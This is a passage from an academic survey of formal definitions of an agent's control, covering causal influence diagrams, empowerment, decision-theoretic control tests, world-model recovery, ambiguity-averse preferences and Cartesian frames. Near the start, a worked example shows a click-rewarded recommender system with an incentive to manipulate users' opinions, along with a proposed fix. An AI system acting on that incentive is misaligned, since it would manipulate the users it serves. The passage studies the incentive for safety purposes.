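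Value of control measures what an agent would gain from being able to control a variable, whether or not it has that ability. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used a comparison of this kind to define an "intervention incentive". According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), that definition overstates an agent's incentives because it includes events that the agent can't feasibly bring about.

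Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and let X(a′) be the value that X would have taken under some other decision a′. We give X that value while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected payoff given what the agent observed:

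E(U[X ← X(a′)]) ≠ E(U).

Their worked example is a system that recommends posts and gets a payoff for clicks. The graph has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In this graph, the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such paths. The user's original opinions have value of control, but they don't lie on such a path because the posts can't change them.

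An example with invented numbers illustrates the definition. Suppose that a heated post makes the user angry and a calm post does not, and that an angry user clicks with probability 0.6 and a calm user with probability 0.3, whichever post is shown. The best policy is to show the heated post, which yields 0.6 expected clicks. If we still show the heated post but give the user the opinions that a calm post would have produced, expected clicks fall to 0.3. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that the influenced opinions no longer affect its reward.

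If the path is missing, no choice of functions and probabilities can create the incentive, so a finding of "no incentive" holds even when the probabilities are unknown, as long as the arrows are right. For example, in the three-bit diagram without an arrow from a to d, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on d for any q. When the path exists, some choices of functions and probabilities create the incentive and others may not.

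With an arrow from a to d, the agent can, oddly, have an instrumental control incentive on an adversarial variable if that variable is perfectly predictable. Suppose d always takes the opposite value to a, and the payoff is 1 when d is 1. The agent then sets a to 0 to make d equal 1.

Later work separates incentives from effects and intentions. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) adds an impact incentive, which also covers influence that is only a side effect of pursuing the payoff. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, and shows that intention and instrumental control incentives share graphical criteria. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

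### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general measure of an agent's control that needs no payoff function. One inspiration was the board game Othello, where players do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. They instead treated acting as sending a message. The agent transmits a signal through its actions and receives it later through its sensors, with the rest of the world as the channel.

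Let p(s | a) be the probability that the sensors end up in state s after action a. If the agent picks actions with probabilities p(a), the sensors reach state s with overall probability p(s) = Σ p(a) · p(s | a). Empowerment is the capacity of the channel, measured in bits:

max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(s | a) · log₂[ p(s | a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all actions and sensor states. If the sensor state is equally likely after every action, the ratio in the brackets is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has no empowerment. If n actions lead to n results that the sensors can always tell apart, the agent has log₂ n bits. An action can also be a whole sequence of moves, with the sensors read at the end. The probabilities p(a) serve only to measure the channel. A later introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), points out that an agent driven by empowerment does not act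 according to them.

Suppose the agent sets a without seeing d, and its sensors show only whether the two match. If d is a fair coin, a match has probability 1/2 whichever value the agent picks, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If d is 1 with probability 0.9, setting a to 1 produces a match with probability 0.9 and setting it to 0 produces one with probability 0.1. The maximum comes from picking both values equally often, which makes a match and a mismatch equally likely overall. The ratios are then 1.8 and 0.2, and the capacity is

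0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The table shows how all the measures change with the probability assigned to d.

| Probability that d is 1 | Best chance of a match | Gain from controlling d | Empowerment over the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The agent has the same two options in every row. If it knows nothing about d, it has no grounds for choosing one row over another, so the model does not determine how much influence the agent has.

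In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs. An agent that believes d is 1 with probability 0.9, when d is really a fair coin flip, has 0.53 bits of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment.

They illustrate the measure with a maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right have the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, or 1 bit of empowerment. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm first, it stays trapped there and has 0 bits. Similarly,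 in the three-bit system, the agent's empowerment over the match rises from 0 to 1 bit if it sees a fair d before it sets a.

The result also depends on what the sensors record. A standard software version of the maze reports the agent's position as well as what it finds there, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Similarly, if the agent's sensors record *a* itself as well as the match, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment whatever the value of *q*.

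### Empowerment with other agents

Other agents enter this calculation as sources of randomness. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an agent that maximises its empowerment avoids collisions with others whose behaviour it can't predict, because interacting with them reduces its empowerment. Hostility makes no difference to the measure. If an enemy's move d is always the opposite of the agent's action a, and the agent's sensors show d, the agent has one bit of empowerment over that move. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

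Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a human and a robot that act at the same time. To compute the human's empowerment, they hold the robot's policy fixed and average over its actions:

p(s′ | s, h) = Σ π(r | s) · P(s′ | s, h, r),

where h is the human's action, r is the robot's, and the sum runs over r. The robot becomes part of the human's environment, with known probabilities.

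They show that a robot that maximises the human's empowerment can leave the human unable to achieve any of their goals. In their example, the human has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one robot policy, the human can flip any of seven switches that affect none of the goals, but can't make progress towards a goal. With eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, the human's empowerment is 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Under another policy, the switches are frozen and the human can reach any of the four goals, but empowerment is only log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues had accepted that empowerment counts influence even when it is useless. They wrote that if an animal in total darkness could produce a flash of light, empowerment would favour keeping both the flash and the eyes that see it, whether or not the flash was useful.

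Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is based on the probability that the human would attain each goal if they pursued it. They prove that when these probabilities are high, the outcome must carry at least a certain amount of information about which goal the human was pursuing, and that this information cannot exceed empowerment. With q = 0.9, an agent in the three-bit system can choose either goal, "a equals d" or "a differs from d", and attain it with probability 0.9. If the two goals are equally likely and each contributes its unmodified probability of attainment to the measure, the lower and upper limits are both 0.53 bits.

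However, information about the goal doesn't imply success. In another of their examples, a human with two goals has a 0.9 probability of attaining whichever one they pursue. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the result of pursuing the other, an observer learns just as much about the human's goal, but the human never attains it.

### An agent that includes itself in its world-model

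These measures assume that the variable the agent chooses is already specified. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) tries to derive it from the agent's own beliefs and desires. He starts from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns a probability and a desirability to every statement it considers, including statements about its own acts. Jeffrey's theory ranks the agent's options but does not identify which statements describe options.

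Herrmann proposes that an agent sees itself as controlling a partition (a set of statements of which exactly one is true) if the probabilities it gives those statements track how desirable it finds them. His example is Hyperion, a titan deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. Fighting is worthwhile if Apollo comes alone, but not if his sister Artemis helps him. If Hyperion controls whether he fights, learning that Artemis will help should lower the probability he gives to fighting. If he were only waiting to see what happened, the news would make fighting less desirable to him without making it less probable.

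For complete control, each statement A in the partition needs some possible evidence E, which may be no news at all, such that:

- given E, A is more desirable than every other statement in the partition;
- if the agent learns E, the probability of A becomes 1.

In addition, any evidence that meets the first condition for a statement must meet the second. Herrmann distinguishes E being true from the agent learning E, because Artemis might help Apollo without Hyperion finding out. For partial control between two statements, learning E only has to make A more probable than the truth of E alone does.

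To apply the test to the three-bit system, suppose the payoff is "a equals d" and d is set by a fair coin toss. The agent learns d half the time, and otherwise sets a by its own coin toss. Learning that d is 1 makes "a is 1" more desirable and also certain, and learning that d is 0 does the same for "a is 0", so the agent takes itself to control a. If the payoff is instead "c equals d", learning that d is 1 makes "c is 1" more desirable but leaves its probability at 1/2, so the agent does not take itself to control c.

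If the agent instead learns c and expects an opponent to prevent a match, the more desirable value of d becomes less probable. The test correctly shows that the agent does not control d, but running it requires the agent to have probabilities for what the opponent will do.

In this account, control exists only in the agent's uncertainty, because a complete description of the world settles whether each act happens. An agent certain to set a to 1, whatever it learns, faces no decision in Herrmann's sense, so a fails the test for control even though the payoff "a is 1" has a guaranteed value of 1. Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is sufficient for control or only necessary.

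### Recovering a world-model from behaviour

Herrmann starts from an agent's beliefs and works toward its control, but others have tried to infer a world-model from successful control. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that this theorem shows only that a certain kind of regulator acts deterministically, which it could do by taking the same action in every state. They prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals.

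The environment is assumed to be a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the full state, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that maps the history so far and the current goal to an action. For every goal of depth n or less, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

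The theorem states that the policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.9 and the agent is optimal (δ = 0) for goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.06. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, this limit rises to about 0.085. An optimal agent would need to handle goals of depth 1,801 to lower the limit to 0.01. The error can be large relative to P for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent may have little information about unlikely events.

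Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. In the repeated three-bit system, we could ask for either "d is 1 at most r times in ten rounds" or "d is 1 more than r times". The agent's first action commits it to one of the two, and a good agent picks the more probable one. If d is 1 with probability 0.9, the agent picks "more than 8 times" when r is 8, because that has probability 0.74. When r is 9, it switches to "at most 9 times", which has probability 0.65. An optimal agent switches at this point only if the probability that d is 1 is between about 0.84 and 0.93, and more rounds would narrow the range.

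Agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need a world-model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal for every one of these goals without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested the recovery method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

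*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. Randomising makes the estimate less accurate, but the error still shrinks to zero as the depth grows. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Both theorems assume that each transition has one fixed probability to be recovered. Suppose instead that an opponent sets d after seeing the agent's first action. The opponent sets d to 1 in every round if the agent has committed to "at most r times", and to 0 if it has committed to "more than r times". Both options then have a guaranteed value of 0 for any r from 0 to 9, so the agent's choice between them provides no information.

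A less extreme case is harder to detect. Richens and colleagues note that their method can also recover an agent's own beliefs, if the agent acts almost optimally by its own world-model. An agent might assume only that d is 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 in each round, and compare options by their worst cases. The worst case for "at most r times" is a probability of 0.8 in every round, and for "more than r times" it is 0.2. In nine rounds, this agent prefers "more than r times" when r is below 4, prefers "at most r times" when r is above 4, and is indifferent when r is 4. An agent that believes d is a fair coin has exactly the same preferences. The method would return a probability of about 1/2 for both agents, although the first has no single probability for d.

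## Sets of probabilities and the two-selves theorem, 1989 to 2025

As in the last example, two agents can rank bets on d in exactly the same way even if one believes that d is a fair coin and the other believes only that d is 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. But they choose differently between a sure payment of 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if d is 1. The first agent values the bet at 0.5 and takes it. The second reasons by the worst case, so it values the bet at 0.2 and takes the 0.4. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities "ambiguity", and since the 1960s they have used choices like this to study how people deal with it.

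### Ellsberg's urn

In "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described plausible choices that no single probability can explain. Akita and Nakamura's *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) uses a version with a box of 100 balls, each red or blue, in an unknown proportion. One bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the box is red, and another pays $100 if it is blue. The alternative is a fair coin toss for $100. People typically prefer the coin toss to either bet.

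Suppose a person with this pattern assigned probability r to red. The first preference means that r is below 1/2. The second means that 1 − r is below 1/2, so r is above 1/2. No number satisfies both conditions.

The earlier urn, with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, also comes from Ellsberg. The typical person prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, which implies a probability of blue below 1/3. The same person prefers a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which implies a probability of blue above 1/3. The maximin rule favours red in the first comparison. It also favours "blue or yellow" in the second, because the lowest probability of winning that bet is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow".

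### The axioms behind maximin

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which patterns of choice amount to following the maximin rule. They worked with acts. An act assigns a lottery over prizes to each state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Mixing two acts half and half means that in each state the person has an even chance of getting what the first act gives there and an even chance of getting what the second gives. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, list the axioms as follows:

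- Weak order: the person can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Nondegeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.
- Archimedean axiom: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Certainty independence: mixing f and g with the same constant act, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.
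- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, every mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which the third act can be any act. Suppose a person facing Ellsberg's box finds the bets on red and blue equally good, and each is mixed half and half with the bet on red. The first mixture is the bet on red. The second gives an even chance of $100 whichever ball comes out, like the coin. Under the stronger axiom the two mixtures are equally good, so the person cannot prefer the coin to the bet on red.

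Certainty independence does not apply here, because the bet on red is not constant. Mixing an act with a constant one reduces the variation in its payoff but can't eliminate it, whereas mixing the bets on red and blue eliminates the variation. Such a mixture is a hedge, and uncertainty aversion means that a hedge between two equally good acts is never worse than either one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy all six axioms exactly when there are a utility scale for lotteries and a credal set P such that the person ranks acts by

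V(f) = min over p in P of E_p(f).

Here f is a payoff function that gives the utility of each state's lottery, and E_p(f) is its expected value under p. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. If red has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and the prize has a utility of 100, each bet is worth 40 and the even mixture is worth 50.

Milnor had objected that under the worst-case rule, adding a constant to every option's payoff in one of nature's columns can change the ranking of the options. Certainty independence allows this, since it requires the ranking to stay the same only when the amount added is the same in every column.

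The set P describes the person's choices and may have little to do with the evidence. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, for example, concerns people who dislike falling short of what they expected. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues prove in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2026) that such a person follows the maxmin rule as if playing against an adversarial Nature that can multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + β. If β is 1 and a fair coin pays 1 on heads, Nature doubles the odds of tails, so the bet is worth 1/3. This person's set contains many distributions even though the coin's true probabilities are known.

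### Giving up uncertainty aversion

People do not avoid ambiguity consistently. For an urn with balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions, Chandrasekher and colleagues report that most experimental subjects prefer a known 0.5 chance of winning to a bet on five of the colours, but many prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 0.1 chance. Ellsberg had conjectured this pattern. Uncertainty aversion rules out the second preference if the ten colours are equally attractive to bet on. Mixing the ten single-colour bets equally gives a known 0.1 chance, and uncertainty aversion requires that mixture to be at least as good as each bet.

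In 2004, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci studied the preferences that remain when we drop uncertainty aversion and keep the other five axioms. They called them invariant biseparable preferences. Let V(f) be the utility of a constant act that is exactly as good as f. By certainty independence, f and this constant act stay equally good after we mix both with another constant k, so

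V(αf + (1 − α)k) = αV(f) + (1 − α)k.

Setting k to 0 shows that V scales with f, and combining this with the general formula shows that it also shifts with constants. The evaluation therefore has three properties:

- if f pays at least as much as g in every state, V(f) ≥ V(g);
- V(λf) = λV(f) for every λ ≥ 0;
- V(f + k) = V(f) + k for every constant k.

These are the properties that still hold in McIver and Morgan's theory when a program combines coin tosses, demonic choices and angelic choices. The guaranteed value in the three-bit system also has them.

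Ghirardato and his colleagues showed that every such V lies between a worst and a best case:

V(f) = α(f) · min over p in C of E_p(f) + (1 − α(f)) · max over p in C of E_p(f),

where C is a credal set and the weight α(f) may differ from one payoff to the next. With a weight of 1 the evaluation is fully pessimistic, and with a weight of 0 it is fully optimistic.

Even a fixed weight can reproduce the choices from the ten-colour urn. If each colour has a probability of at least 0.05, the probability of any one colour is between 0.05 and 0.55, and that of any five colours together is between 0.25 and 0.75. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst case, a bet on one colour is worth 0.2, more than 0.1, and a bet on five is worth 0.4, less than 0.5.

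The formula describes every invariant biseparable preference, but not every choice of C and α gives one, because a weight that varies freely between bets can make a bet worth less than another that never pays more. Suppose there are three states and C contains all distributions. If the weight is 0 for a bet that pays 1 in the first state only, that bet is worth 1. If the weight is 1 for a bet that pays 1 in the first two states, that bet is worth 0, although it never pays less than the first bet.

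### The theorem and its proof

Chandrasekher and colleagues, whose paper merges two working papers from 2019, found a formula without this defect. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proved it for infinitely many states as well. An evaluation V has the three properties exactly when there is a family 𝒫 of credal sets such that

V(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of min over p in P of E_p(f).

One direction is easy to prove. Every family gives a valid V, because an average has all three properties and taking a minimum or maximum of such evaluations preserves them.

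For the other direction, suppose there are finitely many states. For each payoff function f, let P_f be the set of distributions p with E_p(f) ≥ V(f). This set is closed and convex because it consists of the solutions of one linear inequality. It is not empty, because V(f) cannot exceed the highest payoff in f, and a distribution that makes this payoff certain belongs to the set. The family of all the sets P_f represents V, as we can check for any payoff function g:

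1. Every distribution in P_g gives g an expected value of at least V(g), so the maximum over the family is at least V(g).
2. Suppose some other set P_f guaranteed more than V(g). We can subtract constants from f and g until V(f) and V(g) are both 0, which leaves P_f unchanged. Then every p with E_p(f) ≥ 0 has E_p(g) ≥ m, for some m above 0.
3. By the duality theorem of linear programming, there is a λ ≥ 0 such that g ≥ λf + m in every state.
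4. The three properties now give V(g) ≥ λV(f) + m = m, which contradicts V(g) = 0. So no set in the family guarantees more than V(g).

These sets can be larger than necessary. Chandrasekher and colleagues trim them to a smallest set of "relevant priors". A person's preferences determine this set uniquely, and it is the same as the set C that Ghirardato and his colleagues had identified.

Xia's proof starts from the set of payoff functions whose value under V is at least 0. Multiplying a payoff function by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, so the set contains every positive multiple of its members and is therefore a cone. The cone need not be convex, but it is a union of convex cones, each corresponding to one credal set.

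### The leader and the follower

Both papers present the formula as a game between two selves in one person. The optimistic self first chooses a set P from the family to make the value of f high. The pessimistic self then chooses a distribution from P to make the value low. The rule is maxmin if the family has only one set, because the optimistic self then has no choice, and maxmax if every set contains a single distribution, because the pessimistic self then has none.

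The same V can also have the pessimistic self as leader:

V(f) = min over Q in 𝒬 of max over q in Q of E_q(f).

To see why, define V*(f) = −V(−f). This function also has the three properties, so it has a max-min formula, and changing the signs back gives a min-max formula for V. The two families are usually different.

In the three-bit system, suppose the agent sets a, the opponent then sees a and picks d, and the coin c lands last. The first family has two sets, one for each value of a. Each set fixes a, allows any probability for d, and makes c an independent fair coin. The second family has four sets, one for each of the opponent's strategies for responding to a. For the payoff "a equals d", both families give 0. If the agent acts after the coin lands, it has four strategies, so the first family has four sets instead of two.

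Suppose the family of sets stays the same but the two selves swap the order of their moves, so the pessimistic self names a distribution first. The optimistic self could then respond with a set that excludes it, so only distributions that belong to every set would be safe from exclusion. Xia shows that if this swap never changes the value of an act, the person follows the maxmin rule, with the intersection of all the sets as the credal set. The minimax theorem does not apply in general, because the family need not be convex.

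Many families can represent the same V, but one of them contains all the others:

𝒫* = all credal sets P such that min over p in P of E_p(f) ≤ V(f) for every f.

Adding such a set to a family never raises the maximum, and a family that represents V can contain only sets of this kind. For a person who follows the maxmin rule with credal set P₀, the maximal family consists of all credal sets that contain P₀. The same person's maximal min-max family is much larger, since it consists of all credal sets that share at least one distribution with P₀. Xia uses the maximal families to compare people's aversion to ambiguity. If two people have the same utilities, the first is more averse to ambiguity than the second exactly when the first person's 𝒫* is contained in the second's.

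The overlap between the sets also matters. Chandrasekher and colleagues measure a person's attitude to an event E by the index

1 − m(E) − m(not E),

where m(E) is the known chance of a prize that the person finds exactly as good as winning the prize if E happens. A positive index indicates aversion to ambiguity. In the three-bit system, the index is 1 for "d is 1", 0 for "c is 1" and −1 for "a is 1". They prove that it can be negative only if two sets in the family have no probability of E in common. The sets for a = 0 and a = 1 are an extreme case, since one gives "a is 1" a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1.

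### Four bets on one urn

Akita and Nakamura work through an example by the economist Mark Machina in which the optimistic self has a real choice. An urn holds 100 balls. Fifty are red or blue and fifty are green or purple, and nobody knows either split. Let b be the probability of drawing blue and g the probability of drawing green, each between 0 and 1/2. The family has two sets. In the first, b is 1/4 and g can be anything in its range. In the second, g is 1/4 and b can be anything in its range.

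| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple | Worst case in the first set | Worst case in the second set | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The expected payoff of bet B is 50 + 200g, so only the split between green and purple matters. The optimistic self picks the second set, where g is fixed, and the bet is worth 100. The expected payoff of bet A is 50 + 100b + 100g. Whichever set the optimistic self picks, the pessimistic self can set whichever of b and g that set doesn't fix to 0, so the bet is worth 75. Bet C mirrors B, and bet D mirrors A.

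Experimental subjects who dislike ambiguity typically prefer B to A and C to D, but many standard models rank all four bets equally. A maxmin evaluation over both sets together reverses both preferences, giving A, B, C and D values of 75, 50, 50 and 75. The two-selves evaluation still reflects ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. It gives a value of 50 to a bet that pays 100 on red or blue, an event with a known probability, and only 25 to a bet that pays 100 on blue or green.

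### An attitude or a power

Nothing in this example changes the balls in the urn. Chandrasekher and colleagues treat the optimistic self as one of two conflicting forces that determine which belief a person uses. They also offer a reading in which a single self picks the most favourable available attitude to ambiguity. Akita and Nakamura suggest that the person may be gathering information, thinking the problem through, correcting a habit of excessive caution or calming a fear. Of these, only gathering information involves acting on the world, and even that changes only what the person knows about the urn.

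An optimist and an agent with control can value bets in the same way. Suppose an optimist gives red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and always uses the best case, so that a bet paying 100 on red and a bet paying 100 on blue are worth 60 each. Someone who can influence the draw might have the same negative index. However, if one optimist pays 60 for the bet on red and another pays 60 for the bet on blue, they spend 120 in total and get back only 100. An agent that controls a variable a and holds a bet paying 1 if a is 1 can set a to 1 and collect the full payoff.

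The max-min formula can therefore describe a controllable variable if we read the choice of a set as an action, as Kosoy does with ambidistributions, although economists derived the formula for something else. Economists come close to this reading in models of moral hazard, their term for hidden choices, such as effort at work, that affect the odds. Akita and Nakamura list Ludvig Sinander's 2024 moral hazard model as a special case of their own, in which each available set contains a single distribution and each distribution has a cost.

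### Comparing acts directly

The two-selves formula assigns a value to each act separately. In Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, the person applies the max-min rule to the difference between two acts instead. In these "generalised Bewley preferences", f is at least as good as g if

max over P in 𝒫 of min over p in P of [E_p(f) − E_p(g)] ≥ 0.

In other words, the family must contain at least one set in which every distribution gives f at least as high an expected utility as the other act. If the family has only one set, this is Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, which can leave acts unranked. For example, if the probabilities of red in the set range from 0.4 to 0.6, neither the bet on red nor a sure 50 is at least as good as the other.

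With several sets, the ranking can also contradict itself, as it does with the two sets for a = 0 and a = 1. Under the first, a sure payoff of 0 is at least as good as the payoff "a is 1", because both are worth 0 when a is 0. Under the second, "a is 1" is at least as good as a sure payoff of 1. Yet a sure 1 is better than a sure 0. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that such reversals between sure payoffs are impossible exactly when every two sets in the family share a distribution. The sets that represent control over a have no distribution in common, so this way of comparing acts suits an uncertain person better than an agent with control. The two-selves formula avoids the reversal because it finds the best set for each payoff before comparing the values.

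They also show that a person can rank every pair of acts exactly when no payoff function and threshold exist such that every set contains one distribution with an expected payoff above the threshold and another with an expected payoff below it. If the ranking is complete and also free of reversals between sure payoffs, swapping the maximum and minimum in the formula makes no difference. With only two states, such a person must be an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

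Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, drop the leader and require the two selves to agree. One act is at least as good as another only if both its worst case and its best case are at least as high. An act worth between 20 and 80 then beats one worth between 10 and 70, but the person cannot rank it against one worth between 30 and 60. They show that a person who has to decide anyway, and who follows the five axioms that remain without uncertainty aversion, values each act at a weighted average of its worst and best cases, with the same weight for every act.

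### Randomising before and after the draw

In Akita and Nakamura's model, the timing of a coin toss matters because the person chooses one credal set before the toss and must use it for whichever bet the toss selects. Bets B and C are each worth 100, but under different sets. Under either set, one bet is worth 100 and the other 50, so a fair toss between them before the draw is worth only (50 + 100)/2 = 75. Someone who could choose the set after seeing the toss would get 100. The agent in the three-bit system gains in the same way when it sets a after seeing c.

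A toss before the draw never helps in this model, because the pessimistic self responds separately to each bet the toss can select. If the credal set contains every distribution of d, a toss between the bets "d is 1" and "d is 0" is worth 0. Randomising raised the agent's guaranteed value from 0 to 1/2 in the blind game, but only because the opponent could not see the result. Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's 2020 model, which Akita and Nakamura compare with theirs, describes a person who expects a toss before the draw to work as a hedge.

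Akita and Nakamura also let each credal set have a cost, which the person subtracts from the expected payoff. Their reason is a second example of Machina's, with an urn of 101 balls, of which 50 are red or blue and 51 are green or purple:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple | Value with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 149.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 99.3 |
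| 4 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 99.5 |

The extra ball gives bets 2 and 4 a slight advantage over bets 1 and 3. Machina conjectured that people would still prefer bet 1 to bet 2, because the chances in bet 1 are known, but would prefer bet 4 to bet 3, because both are ambiguous.

No family of credal sets without costs can produce this pattern. Let G pay 300 on red or blue, and let H pay 300 on red or green. Bet 1 is a mixture of one third G and two thirds a sure 150, and bet 2 is the same mixture with H in place of G. By certainty independence, a person who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must prefer G to H. Bet 3 is two thirds G and one third H, while bet 4 is one third G and two thirds H. Since the chance of winning G is known to be 50/101, the value of a mixture of G and H is the weighted average of their values, so this person must also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

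When narrowing down the probabilities has a cost, adding a constant to every payoff still changes the evaluation by that constant, but doubling the payoffs no longer doubles the evaluation, because it does not double the cost. Xia's paper has a related theorem for preferences that shift with constants but need not scale, which uses a penalty on each distribution instead of a credal set. The guaranteed value of a game always scales with its payoffs, so Machina's example counts against the two-selves formula as an account of how people choose, but not as a description of what an agent can secure.

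## Cartesian frames, 2020 to 2021

Unlike the economists, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from an agent's actions and left out probabilities. He published his theory in twelve online posts, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* in October 2020.

Most models of an agent fix in advance a boundary that observations cross in one direction and actions in the other. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Garrabrant and Abram Demski objected that a real agent is part of the environment it acts on, and has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other. Garrabrant's introduction to Cartesian frames adds that most models assume one list of variables and offer no way to switch to another list or level of detail. When a person speaks, for example, their output could be the movements of their mouth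 or the words. A company could be one agent, or each department could be an agent whose environment includes the others.

Garrabrant kept the division into agent and environment but treated it as one of many ways to divide the same set of possible worlds.

### A table of worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and the function · takes an option a from A and an option e from E and returns a world a · e in W. If both sets are finite, we can write the frame as a table. In Garrabrant's main example, an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rain or sun:

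| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The table resembles a game's payoff table, but its entries are worlds. Replacing each world with its payoff to the agent gives the table of a zero-sum game. The columns can represent someone else's choices or what the agent does not know.

Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces and had used them to generalise matrices, algebras and partial orders. In physics, *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025) uses one side of a Chu space to represent an intervention and the other to represent the context in which it takes place.

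A row can also be a whole policy. An agent that sees the weather before it decides has four rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always umbrella | ur | us |
| Never umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

Game theorists turn a tree of moves into a table by listing strategies in this way. Garrabrant describes much of his project as doing the reverse, working out from the unlabeled table alone who could see what, and when.

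### What the agent can ensure, control and observe

A property of the world is a set S of worlds, namely those in which the property holds. Garrabrant defines four relations between an agent and a property:

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option a that means "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁". In each column where a produces a world in S, that world must be the one a₀ produces there. In every other column, it must be the one a₁ produces.

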